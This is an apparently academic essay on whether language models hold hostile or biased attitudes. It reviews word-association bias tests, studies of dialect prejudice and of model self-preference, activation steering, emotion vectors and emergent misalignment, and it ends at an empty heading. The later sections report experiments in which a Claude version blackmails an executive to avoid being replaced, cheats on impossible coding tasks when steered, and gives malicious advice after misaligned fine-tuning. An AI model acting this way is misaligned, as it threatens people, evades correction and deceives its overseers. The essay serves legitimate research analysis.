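Researchers turned to indirect measures because language models had begun to do well on direct ones. Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 some standard tests in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint of work published in PNAS in 2025. One test had questions about pairs of people that could not be answered from the information given. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

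They then gave eight models a word-association test. The prompt contains two group words, such as "girl" and "boy", and a list of other words, and the model has to write one of the two after each word on the list. The score is

bias = (stereotypical share of the words given to A) + (stereotypical share of the words given to B) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When choosing between "white" and "black", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

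Bai and colleagues used more than 33,000 prompts to test language models' associations for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the stereotypes. A second set of prompts asked for decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one as an executive and the other as a secretary. It more often recommended the Black candidate as the secretary. Bias in decisions was widespread but weaker than bias in associations, and the models refused about a fifth of the tasks.

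Some details suggest that these scores do not measure hostility. The strongest racial associations involved the words "black" and "dark", while associations were weaker for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones. English also uses "black" for gloomy moods and disastrous days, so part of the score may come from these other meanings rather than from any link to people. On sexual orientation, the models instead favoured gay candidates. If a gap between groups were enough to show hostility, this result would show hostility towards heterosexual people, which few would accept.

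The forced choice also exaggerates small differences. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time. It endorsed science for female students about 91 per cent of the time and the humanities 100 per cent of the time. A model with a preference this small could still assign nearly every woman to the humanities if it had to assign one person to science and one to the humanities.

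To test whether associations correlate with decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. A rise from 0 to 1 in the association score corresponded to about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4 made its decision with its own word list in context, so it may partly have been continuing that pattern. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, however, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) cite the case of GPT-4o, a later model that strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when selecting people for them.

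Bai and colleagues do not think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model without these associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The word-association test also cannot distinguish a historian of prejudice from a bigot if both write down the familiar pairings. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when prompted to reconsider them.

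*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same split in somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with little stereotyping on direct questions and a good deal on indirect ones. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average association score of 0.38 over 12,000 answers on medical topics. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and a very small Qwen model scored 0.22. A larger model has probably learned more about the world's stereotypes, so its higher score need not mean it is more prejudiced.

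### The Straattaal study

The study by Oldenhof and colleagues is unusually informative because it compares direct and indirect measures in both people and models. It concerns Straattaal ("street language"), a way of speaking Dutch that developed in cities among young people, many from families with roots in Turkey, Morocco, Suriname or the Dutch Antilles. Straattaal borrows words such as "doekoe" for money and "osso" for house. Earlier research found that many Dutch people look down on it and link it with young, working-class men from migrant families.

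Eighty-three Dutch speakers took an Implicit Association Test that paired Straattaal and Standard Dutch words with names such as Murat and Samira or Thomas and Laura. Scores could range from −2 to 2, and the average was 0.99, a strong association between Straattaal and the names of people with a migration background. When the participants then rated the two varieties directly on sliders from 0 to 100, they placed Straattaal about 45 points closer to "with migration background" and about 44 points closer to "negative" than Standard Dutch.

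Seven models did the same rating task. Because a model's reaction times would mean little, they took the word-association test from Bai and colleagues instead of the timed test, with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. Forty more Dutch speakers later took a shorter version of the word-association test, and their score is in the first row of the table. The other two columns give the difference between the ratings of Straattaal and Standard Dutch, where a positive number means a difference in the stereotypical direction.

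| Who answered | Word association (−1 to 1) | Migration background | Negative evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

The word-association column shows how strongly straattaal words are linked with names like Murat, and it doesn't rank prejudice. Straattaal developed in migrant communities, so someone who matches "doekoe" with Murat may only know who uses the word. The test contains no good or bad words to match, so Claude's 0.87 is a strong association but not a negative one. The evaluation column is a closer measure of hostility, and most of the models were much less negative on it than the people were.

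But those evaluation scores are averages over three versions of the prompt. One version told the model to answer as someone who considers himself a Straattaal user, another as someone who does not, and the third gave no such instruction. All seven models rated Straattaal *above* Standard Dutch when they answered as users. Answering as a user moved the evaluation by an average of 56 points compared with no instruction, and 68 points compared with answering as a non-user. The models' default answers were therefore more negative than the averages in the table.

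Among the human participants, users rated Straattaal about 21 points more favourably than non-users did. The models exaggerated this gap roughly threefold, as an actor might when playing a loyal insider. If one sentence in the prompt can turn a low opinion into a high one, the opinion is better attributed to the character the model is playing than to the network.

Oldenhof and colleagues also found that naming the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds in the prompt raised the models' association scores by 0.36 on average, but did not change people's scores. This fits poorly with the idea that the word test uncovers a prejudice that safety training has taught models to hide, because such training should have the most effect when the prompt names the groups. The result is easier to explain if naming the groups helps the models retrieve a well-known association.

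In 100 of the 160 shorter word tests that the forty human participants completed, they gave every Straattaal word to one name and every standard word to the other. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test is an indirect measure of people's explicit attitudes, not their implicit ones, and they warn against automatically treating a model's score on it as evidence of an implicit attitude.

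The correlations fit this warning. Among people, the timed test and the ratings of migration background were only weakly related (0.19). Among models, the correlation between the word test and the same ratings was 0.58 when the prompt did not name the groups. It was higher when the prompt named them, though the paper gives the figure as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both tests draw on the same learned associations. But the correlation for people is across individuals, while the one for models is across seven models under three instructions, so an instruction that shifts both measures would produce a correlation by itself.

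### Dialect prejudice

The best-known work on how models judge speakers is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, Hofmann's team gave models statements with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and asked for adjectives to describe the speaker. The models produced more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English.

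This is a negative association in the full sense, because the adjectives themselves were unfavourable. It also arose from the way someone wrote, without any mention of race. However, the standard dialect is not a neutral baseline, because teachers and employers have long treated it as the correct one. The gap between the two dialects therefore doesn't show how much was derogation of one and how much was favour for the other.

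Later tests used other languages. In a word-association test by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025), models linked speakers of German dialects with adjectives such as "uneducated" and "careless". These associations also affected simulated hiring decisions. Most models in the Straattaal study, including GPT-5.1, showed a lower opinion of that non-standard variety, though the result depended heavily on the perspective they were told to adopt. In both studies, the bias was stronger when the prompt named the variety than when the model had to recognise it from examples. Neither study tested African American English, so they do not show whether newer models still have the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

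### "We" and "they" in Chinese

A model can also treat groups differently when the prompt identifies them only by a pronoun. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the base models, which have had no post-training, wrote more favourably about "us" than about "them". So did some of the post-trained models.

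Liu and colleagues adapted the method for ten Chinese models, five base models and five trained to follow instructions. Software labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched those of human readers for 83.5 per cent of 200 sentences. In nearly every model, sentences about "us" were more often positive and sentences about "them" were more often negative, but many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. An odds ratio of 1.2 would mean, for example, that 20 per cent of sentences about "them" were negative, compared with about 17 per cent of sentences about "us". The differences were larger in base models than in those trained to follow instructions.

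Liu and colleagues call the difference in negative sentences "outgroup hostility", but they had no unlabelled group to compare with. Suppose a model writes negative sentences about 20 per cent of unlabelled groups, 20 per cent of "them" and 10 per cent of "us". The odds ratio would be 2.25, which looks like strong hostility, even though the model is no more negative about "them" than about unlabelled groups. The paper's claim that base models are driven more by negativity towards outgroups than by warmth towards ingroups has the same weakness.

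Another reason for doubt is that a sentiment classifier can count a sentence as negative even if it only reports what others think, as the translation of the landlord's letter does. One of the paper's examples, from a Qwen base model, may be such a sentence: "They are often seen as 'thieves' or 'swindlers.'"

Written Mandarin, unlike English, has a default word for "they" and another for groups consisting only of women, which allowed Liu and colleagues to compare the two. In several models, a classifier gave higher toxicity scores to sentences with the feminine word. The toxicity gaps between "us" and "them" were generally small, about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results also varied across the 240 social groups tested. For sexual orientation, toxicity was higher when the model wrote as "we", so a single score for hostility to outsiders would hide this exception.

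Liu and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 4,079 sentences containing "we" or "they" from a public collection of real Chinese-language chats. The assistant wrote 3,586 of the sentences and users wrote 493. The assistant's sentences showed a clear difference between "us" and "them", with odds ratios about twice as high as those for the users' sentences, which showed no clear difference.

This suggests that the assistant was not just matching the users' tone. But the assistant was ChatGPT, mostly the old GPT-3.5, so these chats are not evidence about Chinese models. Users and assistants also write different kinds of text. Someone who types a one-line request for a story about bandits may get ten sentences about how cruel "they" are. A fairer comparison would match sentences with the same purpose, such as answering a question about a real group.

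### Preference for one's own name

If a model has an ingroup, it might consist of the model and its maker. Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments with eight models to test whether models favour themselves. In the first, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude were given a list that mixed pleasant words such as "love" with unpleasant ones such as "war", and had to write one of two model names after each word. They gave the answer that favoured their own name 87 to 98 per cent of the time.

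The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API without a system prompt identifying the model. It then favoured GPT over Gemini on 53 per cent of the words, close to chance. The figure rose to 94 per cent when a one-line system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 per cent when the line identified it as Gemini. The effect also held for an invented model called Kingo.

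The test measures a preference between two names, and the same score could come from love of one or dislike of the other. GPT-4o matched Gemini with "hate" and "terrible", but this does not by itself show hostility to a competitor. Every word had to go to one of the two names, so a model that gave all the pleasant words to itself had to give the rest to its rival. The models could not have had anything against Kingo, for example, because it did not exist.

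Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings that might affect a decision. In one task, models rated a job candidate who had praised ChatGPT and been dismissive of Gemini, or the reverse. When GPT-4o's prompt said it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised ChatGPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When the prompt said it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. Across all the rating tasks, the models significantly favoured the option on their assigned side in 20 of 24 comparisons. Without a baseline candidate who mentioned neither model, we cannot tell whether the models raised scores for praising their side or lowered them for dismissing it.

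The preference followed whichever identity the prompt assigned. Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. However, that instruction left the assigned name in place, and a character can be biased while claiming to be fair. The results are consistent with a network disposed to favour its current persona. Any coldness towards a particular rival would then belong to the persona and would disappear if the name changed.

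### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would sacrifice people's interests for those of other agents. Each agent was a language model that had a profile and a memory and made a series of decisions. All 64 agents ran on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. Each belonged to one of two arbitrary groups and had to divide points between two others, getting none from its own decision.

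The agent chose one of 13 columns in a table of payoffs. In one version, column 1 gave 19 points to a member of the agent's own group and took 14 from a member of the other group. Column 7 took 2 from each, and column 13 reversed the payoffs of column 1. The three versions of the table differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents chose columns close to column 7.

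| Loss to the other group per point gained | Other group: agents | Other group: humans | Other group: humans, but agents strongly led to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| About 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| About ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

The figures are average column numbers, so a lower number means a bigger advantage for the agent's own group. The agents showed a clear bias when the other group consisted of agents. The bias vanished when the researchers told them that the others were all human, and returned when the researchers led them to doubt that any real humans were there. In the terms used earlier for dispositions, the belief that the others are human seems to mask the bias without removing it.

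Wang and colleagues describe the bias as returning under uncertainty, but in all these runs they pushed the agents towards thinking that no humans were present. They did not test agents that were simply unsure whether humans were present, as an agent that negotiates by email might be. They also tested only one model, which is old and small, so it is too early to say that agents in general behave this way.

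The agents' choices look more like favouritism, with some concern for harm to others, than an attempt to hurt the other group. An agent trying to hurt the other group should move furthest from the middle in the first version, where each point gained does the most damage. The agents moved least in that version and most in the one where helping their own group did the least damage. In one printed example, an agent gave supporting its own group member as its reason, though a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence. A clearer test would add an option that takes points from the other group and gives nothing to anyone.

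Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a related preference without assigning anyone to a group. Models chose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, with one pitch written by a model and the other by a person. They chose the item with the model-written pitch more often than human judges did. The comparison with human judges is useful because better writing should have attracted them too. But a model may simply favor the style it writes in, and then people would lose business to AI systems without the model having a negative disposition towards people.

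### From a difference in scores to an attitude

In a word-association test, the assistant that supposedly demeans lorry drivers might pair "lorry driver" with "stupid" and "teacher" with "clever". To show that this reflects contempt, a researcher would have to rule out more ordinary explanations. She could add occupations with no strong reputation, to see whether drivers score below them or teachers score above them. She could let the assistant answer "neither", so that it no longer has to apply the insult to one of the groups. She could also ask it which stereotypes exist and, separately, which it would rely on.

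The pattern would also have to appear in other tasks, such as scoring job applications, because interpretivists and Schwitzgebel both look for a wide range of behaviour. Each task needs a separate prompt, because otherwise the assistant may be staying consistent with its previous answer. The researcher should also change the system prompt. If the low opinion reverses when the assistant answers as a driver, as it did with Straattaal, she can attribute that opinion to a persona but not to everything the network produces.

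All of this would still be evidence only of a low opinion of drivers. To show hostility, she would need to find demeaning text that the task did not call for, or choices that hurt drivers and benefit nobody. An assistant that passed over drivers only to give teachers an advantage would be unfair to drivers, but that would not be enough to show hostility. None of the studies above tested for this kind of harm separately from favouritism. Their scores also do not identify the internal mechanisms that produce the differences, and the size of a gap is not enough to decide whether to call a model racist.

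## Internal causes of hostile output

Two models could insult users equally often for different reasons. One might have a single internal state that becomes more active whenever the model is about to be rude, whether the user has repeated a question, misspelt a word or mentioned lorry drivers. The other might have a separate habit for each kind of insult, one learned from programming forums and another from old jokes about drivers.

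Counting insults would not distinguish the two models, but the difference matters for changing or predicting their behavior. Suppressing the state in the first model would reduce all its insults at once, and we could expect the same state to cause hostility in untested situations. Training the second model to stop its remarks about spelling would not change its remarks about drivers. There is also a stronger case for attributing a single hostile disposition to the first model, and we need evidence about these internal causes to classify either model under representational theories of attitudes.

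### Extracting a direction and steering with it

A language model processes each token through a series of computational stages called layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the difference between two points is a direction, or vector.

To find a direction for hostility, researchers collect hostile and non-hostile replies, record the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

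v = (mean activation for hostile replies) − (mean activation for non-hostile replies)

In a toy model with two activations, three hostile replies might give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three polite ones (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference between them, v, is (4, 0). The second number might reflect the topic, which cancels out because both sets cover the same topics. If the hostile replies were also shorter, the difference in length would not cancel out, and v would partly represent brevity.

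Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations at one or more layers, or subtracts it, and compares the replies with unsteered ones. A change in the replies is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, because a direction could be active during hostile replies without contributing to them. Very strong steering makes the text incoherent, so researchers limit its strength. Some, including Moskvoretskii and colleagues, also steer with random vectors to check that the effect depends on the particular direction.

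A steering experiment can succeed without showing which part of the intervention worked. Razdan and Balamurugan tested a method that combines a learned filter with two simpler operations, shifting the reference point and scaling up deviations from it. When they removed only the filter, the average change in the target trait was too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero in all twelve comparisons, although well over half of the individual replies changed. Someone who had compared the full method only with an unsteered model could have wrongly credited the filter. Even a plain hostility vector can mix several features, such as insulting words, short sentences and addressing the reader as "you".

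### A hostility vector

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) extracted a hostility vector while studying conflict between two groups in a virtual town. The town's 25 agents ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The researchers chose a model with weaker safety training because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had refused to produce hostility between groups or suppressed it completely in preliminary tests.

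The researchers wrote 40 scenes in which someone meets a member of the other group, for instance at work or in a café. For 20 of the scenes, they told the model to give either a hostile or a calm reply, and sampled several replies to each instruction. GPT-4o rated the replies, and the researchers discarded those that did not match the instruction. They then took the activations at the last token of each remaining reply and subtracted the average for the calm replies from the average for the hostile ones.

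The researchers tested the vector on the other 20 scenes, with no instruction to be hostile or calm. The model wrote ten replies to each scene under each condition, and GPT-4o rated them for hostility from 1 to 5. The average was 1.63 without steering, 1.40 when they subtracted the vector and 4.44 when they added it. Subtracting it could not have lowered the average much, because the unsteered replies were already close to the bottom of the scale.

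The vector may encode acting hostile on request rather than hostility itself, because the researchers built it from replies the model wrote when instructed to be hostile. The test scenes left out that instruction, but adding the vector could have much the same effect as putting it back, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A better test is whether the vector becomes active when nobody has told the model to be hostile. Abdurahman and colleagues came close to this by measuring how far the model's activations pointed along the vector as it processed the beliefs they gave to the agents in the town. Beliefs that the other group posed a "realistic" threat, to safety or resources, or a "symbolic" threat, to values or traditions, activated the vector more than beliefs that denied any threat.

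However, the activations did not match the agents' behaviour. Compared with no threat, symbolic threats raised activation along the vector by 6.4 standard deviations and realistic threats by 3.9. In the town, realistic threats had the larger effect on hostile actions, with a coefficient of 0.33 against 0.16 for symbolic threats. If activation along this vector mainly drove the agents' hostility, the order should have been the same. The mismatch isn't conclusive, because reading a belief is different from acting on it, but it weakens the claim that the threats caused hostile behaviour through this state.

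Abdurahman and colleagues also steered with vectors extracted from the threat beliefs. Hostility rose by 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat, compared with 5.2 for the hostility vector. The researchers suggest that the threat vectors carried over details from their source texts, which made the new scenes less clear.

### Persona vectors

Abdurahman and colleagues adapted their method from the 2025 project on persona vectors by Runjin Chen and colleagues. Chen's team used one system prompt that called for a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, and another that called for its opposite. A model judge then discarded replies that did not show the intended trait or made no sense. Researchers have used such vectors to steer models, monitor changes during training and filter out training data that would encourage a trait. The judge's rubric for "evil" is broad,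 so an "evil" vector covers greed as well as malice.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to find out when such directions form. They extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints, or saved stages, of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex who intends harm and had the model continue the description. Vectors for "evil" and "impolite" were already usable after 0.22 per cent of pre-training. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, so post-training evidently hadn't removed the directions.

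This partly answers the objection about hostility on request, because a direction for harmful behaviour can come from a story about a character, without any instruction to the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared several ways of eliciting the traits. All of them produced vectors that worked, but each brought out different facets of a trait. The phrase "the evil direction" is therefore misleading, because the direction researchers find depends partly on how they elicit the trait.

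Rudeness and malice also responded differently to post-training. In the first stage, when OLMo-3 learned to imitate example dialogues, only the effect of the "impolite" vector weakened. The effect of the "evil" vector weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. If a single state caused both traits, training that weakened one should have weakened the other too. The researchers repeated the analysis on a second model of similar size and got broadly similar results, but they did not test any large commercial assistant.

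Failing to find a hostile direction in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the standard method needs examples of the trait, which the model may refuse to write. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a case in which the method could not extract a direction from a model, but a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned version recovered it. It is not yet known whether such results hold across unrelated models or after further training.

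### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the representations behind apparently emotional behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "hostile" and "angry", about characters experiencing that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over the stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

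The resulting vectors were active in passages that involved the corresponding emotion, even when nobody named it. In one prompt to Claude, a user said they had taken Tylenol and felt great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Similar emotions also had similar vectors, with anger, hostility and frustration in one cluster.

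To test the vectors' effects on preferences, the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −0.74). Adding the vector while Claude read an activity lowered that activity's rating by an average of 303 points. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 15 per cent of the time after a drop of that size.

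But in this experiment, Claude avoided activities when the researchers added the concept of hostility to them, much as a person might turn down a job that sounded unpleasant, which does not show Claude being hostile to anyone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter post on the same study, describes a similar case. A user asked for help getting young, low-income customers with "high-spending behavior" to engage more, and the "angry" vector was active as Claude reasoned about the harm in the request. Here the vector accompanied something closer to disapproval of exploitation than to an attack on a person.

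The blackmail experiments are closer to hostile output, since blackmail involves a threat. Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the figure to 72 per cent, while steering it the opposite way reduced the figure to zero. The released version rarely blackmailed anyone.

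Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with strong steering Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail attempts would make Claude seem less hostile at high levels of anger, although exposing someone out of apparent rage is hardly less hostile than threatening to do so. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. The same threatening behaviour can therefore come from changes to several representations, and removing anger alone would not prevent it.

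Internal measurements can also detect what the text does not reveal. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, steering with "desperate" made Claude cheat more often. In some cases its reasoning remained calm and methodical, with no emotional language. If hostility can work the same way, a polite tone would not show that a model's hostile representations were inactive.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and is driven by representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. They also found no persistent activity that recorded the Assistant's emotional state. The vectors for these concepts tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current or upcoming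 words. When Claude writes a story about a furious landlord, the anger vector can represent the landlord's anger and then subside when the story ends.

The vectors were thus shared among characters. Their activity just after the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity just before Claude's reply (0.11), which was a good predictor of activity during the reply (0.87). For example, a user's complaint that an answer was useless did not simply lead to an annoyed reply. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model could still track a character's emotion over a conversation by attending to its earlier representations. They found emotion concepts that the model can apply to any speaker, and a model can have a concept of hostility without being hostile.

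Goldenberg and Gross make a similar criticism. They think the vectors are learned representations of what emotion words mean, because human emotions don't have such uniform patterns in the brain. They also argue that emotions reorganise attention, speed up decisions and change motivation, whereas Claude's representations only influence what it writes. This second argument is open to doubt, because a model's activations determine which earlier words its later layers draw on. Steering with anger could therefore narrow the model's "attention" in a technical sense, and an experiment could measure whether it does. Even if Goldenberg and Gross are right, a learned concept of anger can still affect how often a model makes threats.

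### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this "emergent misalignment". It seems to be evidence that different kinds of bad behaviour have a common cause, since training on one narrow fault produced many of them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the finding at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and all the copies became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and good advice did not cause it.

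However, a reply could be "misaligned" without being hostile. The researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical. Only three of their 44 test prompts asked for opinions about human beings and four came from vulnerable users, while ten were about health. A high score could therefore come mainly from reckless advice, with no insult or threat.

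To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training, then steered with each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data.

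Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment without training a model on examples of malicious text. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, and they rewarded incorrect answers. Some of the models then referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A score contains very little information, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on a character already represented in the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer support for this from four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned replies up to 62 per cent of the time, and when they traced the important features to a million web documents, they found recurring stories of villains and domination.

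A rival explanation is that the bad training only damages the model's good behaviour, without adding anything new. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of the Qwen2.5 coding model: the base model, the version trained as an assistant, and that assistant after training on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a reply expressing a wish for the power to kill dangerous humans. The assistant assigned it a very low probability, while the base model and the version trained on insecure code assigned it similar, much higher probabilities. He concludes that training on insecure code eroded the earlier safety training and let the base model's behaviour return.

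A result from Wang and colleagues challenges this view. They repeated their experiments on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment before the bad training, so a lack of safety training had not been enough to make it broadly malicious. After the bad training, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. Giordani could reply that the helpful-only model had still learned to be an assistant, and that the bad training eroded this.

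Another of Giordani's experiments suggests that models learn more from training data than its words. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not cause misalignment when users in the data said they wanted the code for teaching. Giordani compared the two datasets and found that they often pushed the model's weights in unrelated or opposite directions, even though their answers were identical. The training evidently depended on what sort of assistant would give that answer to that request. This fits a change of character at least as well as erosion.

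### How robust the shared cause is

Later work has made emergent misalignment look less uniform. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen training datasets. Deception increased fairly consistently, but other changes varied widely. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways, so one might mostly lie while another mostly gave dangerous advice. All the models also became less coherent, and some of the bad answers may reflect general damage to the models. Some of the variation could be chance, because the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

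In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they repeatedly trained models to be bad and then good again, the models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once they controlled for the length of the replies. That casts some doubt on how to interpret Wang and colleagues' report that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, although the two teams' experiments differed. Earlier research had identified a sudden shift in the weights that training adds as an internal sign of misalignment, but this shift did not consistently match how the models behaved. Rao and colleagues think the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than others have claimed, though they do not claim that the phenomenon is unreal.

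The search for features also gives some support to unity. Wang and colleagues found that the same features worked in models trained on different data, and that one feature could separate the misaligned models from the others. It is less informative that steering with each of their ten features changed the misalignment score, because they selected the features for that effect. But there were ten features rather than one, and Vetter and colleagues also found several, related to sarcasm, manipulation, deception and the personas people use to bypass safety training. These behaviours differ from each other. Polite deception, for example, has little in common with mockery except that both are ways of treating someone badly.

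### Circuits for "us" and "them"

Other research traces how a prompt leads to a biased answer. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied why models write more positively after "we" than after "they". They used two versions of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, all of which are old or small by current standards.

In this work, an "edge" is a connection that carries information from one component of a model to a later one. The bias score is the total probability of happy next words minus the total probability of unhappy ones, based on a dictionary of happiness ratings. To estimate an edge's importance, the researchers run the model on a prompt, such as one about "we" and a political identity, and again on a corrupted version in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the identity. They then estimate how much the bias score would change if that edge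 carried its signal from the corrupted run. The most important edges form a "circuit".

Removing the top 1 to 5 per cent of edges accounted for most of the measured effect, so the researchers describe the circuits as sparse. When they kept only the top 30 edges, the score differed from the full model's by 61 to 86 per cent of its original value, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Those 30 edges are therefore far from sufficient to reproduce the effect, although a few edges may be necessary for it.

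The circuits for positivity after "we" and negativity after "they" overlapped only partly, as the second column of the table shows. The other columns show how much the bias score fell when the researchers replaced the signals on the top 1 per cent of edges, or on the same number of random edges.

| Model | Shared edges | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
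| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The circuits for favouring "us" and disparaging "them" are clearly related, since two random sets of edges would share less than 1 per cent. But in Llama-3, two-thirds of the edges in one circuit were absent from the other. We would expect a larger overlap if both behaviours came from one internal source.

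The circuits were not stable either. After training on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts about groups, GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent of its top edges for "we", while Llama-2 kept only 2 per cent. After training designed to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its original top edges for "we". A model might produce the same pattern through different connections, so these changes alone do not show that the bias had gone or changed in character.

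Replacing the signals also damaged the models' ability to judge grammar, complete everyday scenarios and predict ordinary text. Prama and colleagues therefore caution that some of the fall in bias may come from general disruption to the models. A developer could not expect cutting these edges to produce a fair model that still worked well.

These circuits also probably have little to do with hostility. In generated passages of 30 tokens, the average tone was positive for both groups, though more positive for "us". But when single next words were scored, prompts about "them" scored slightly higher than prompts about "us" in all four models, and the study defines a higher score as happier words. The circuits may therefore carry information about positive and negative tone in general, with no special role in derogating outsiders.

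### One basis or several

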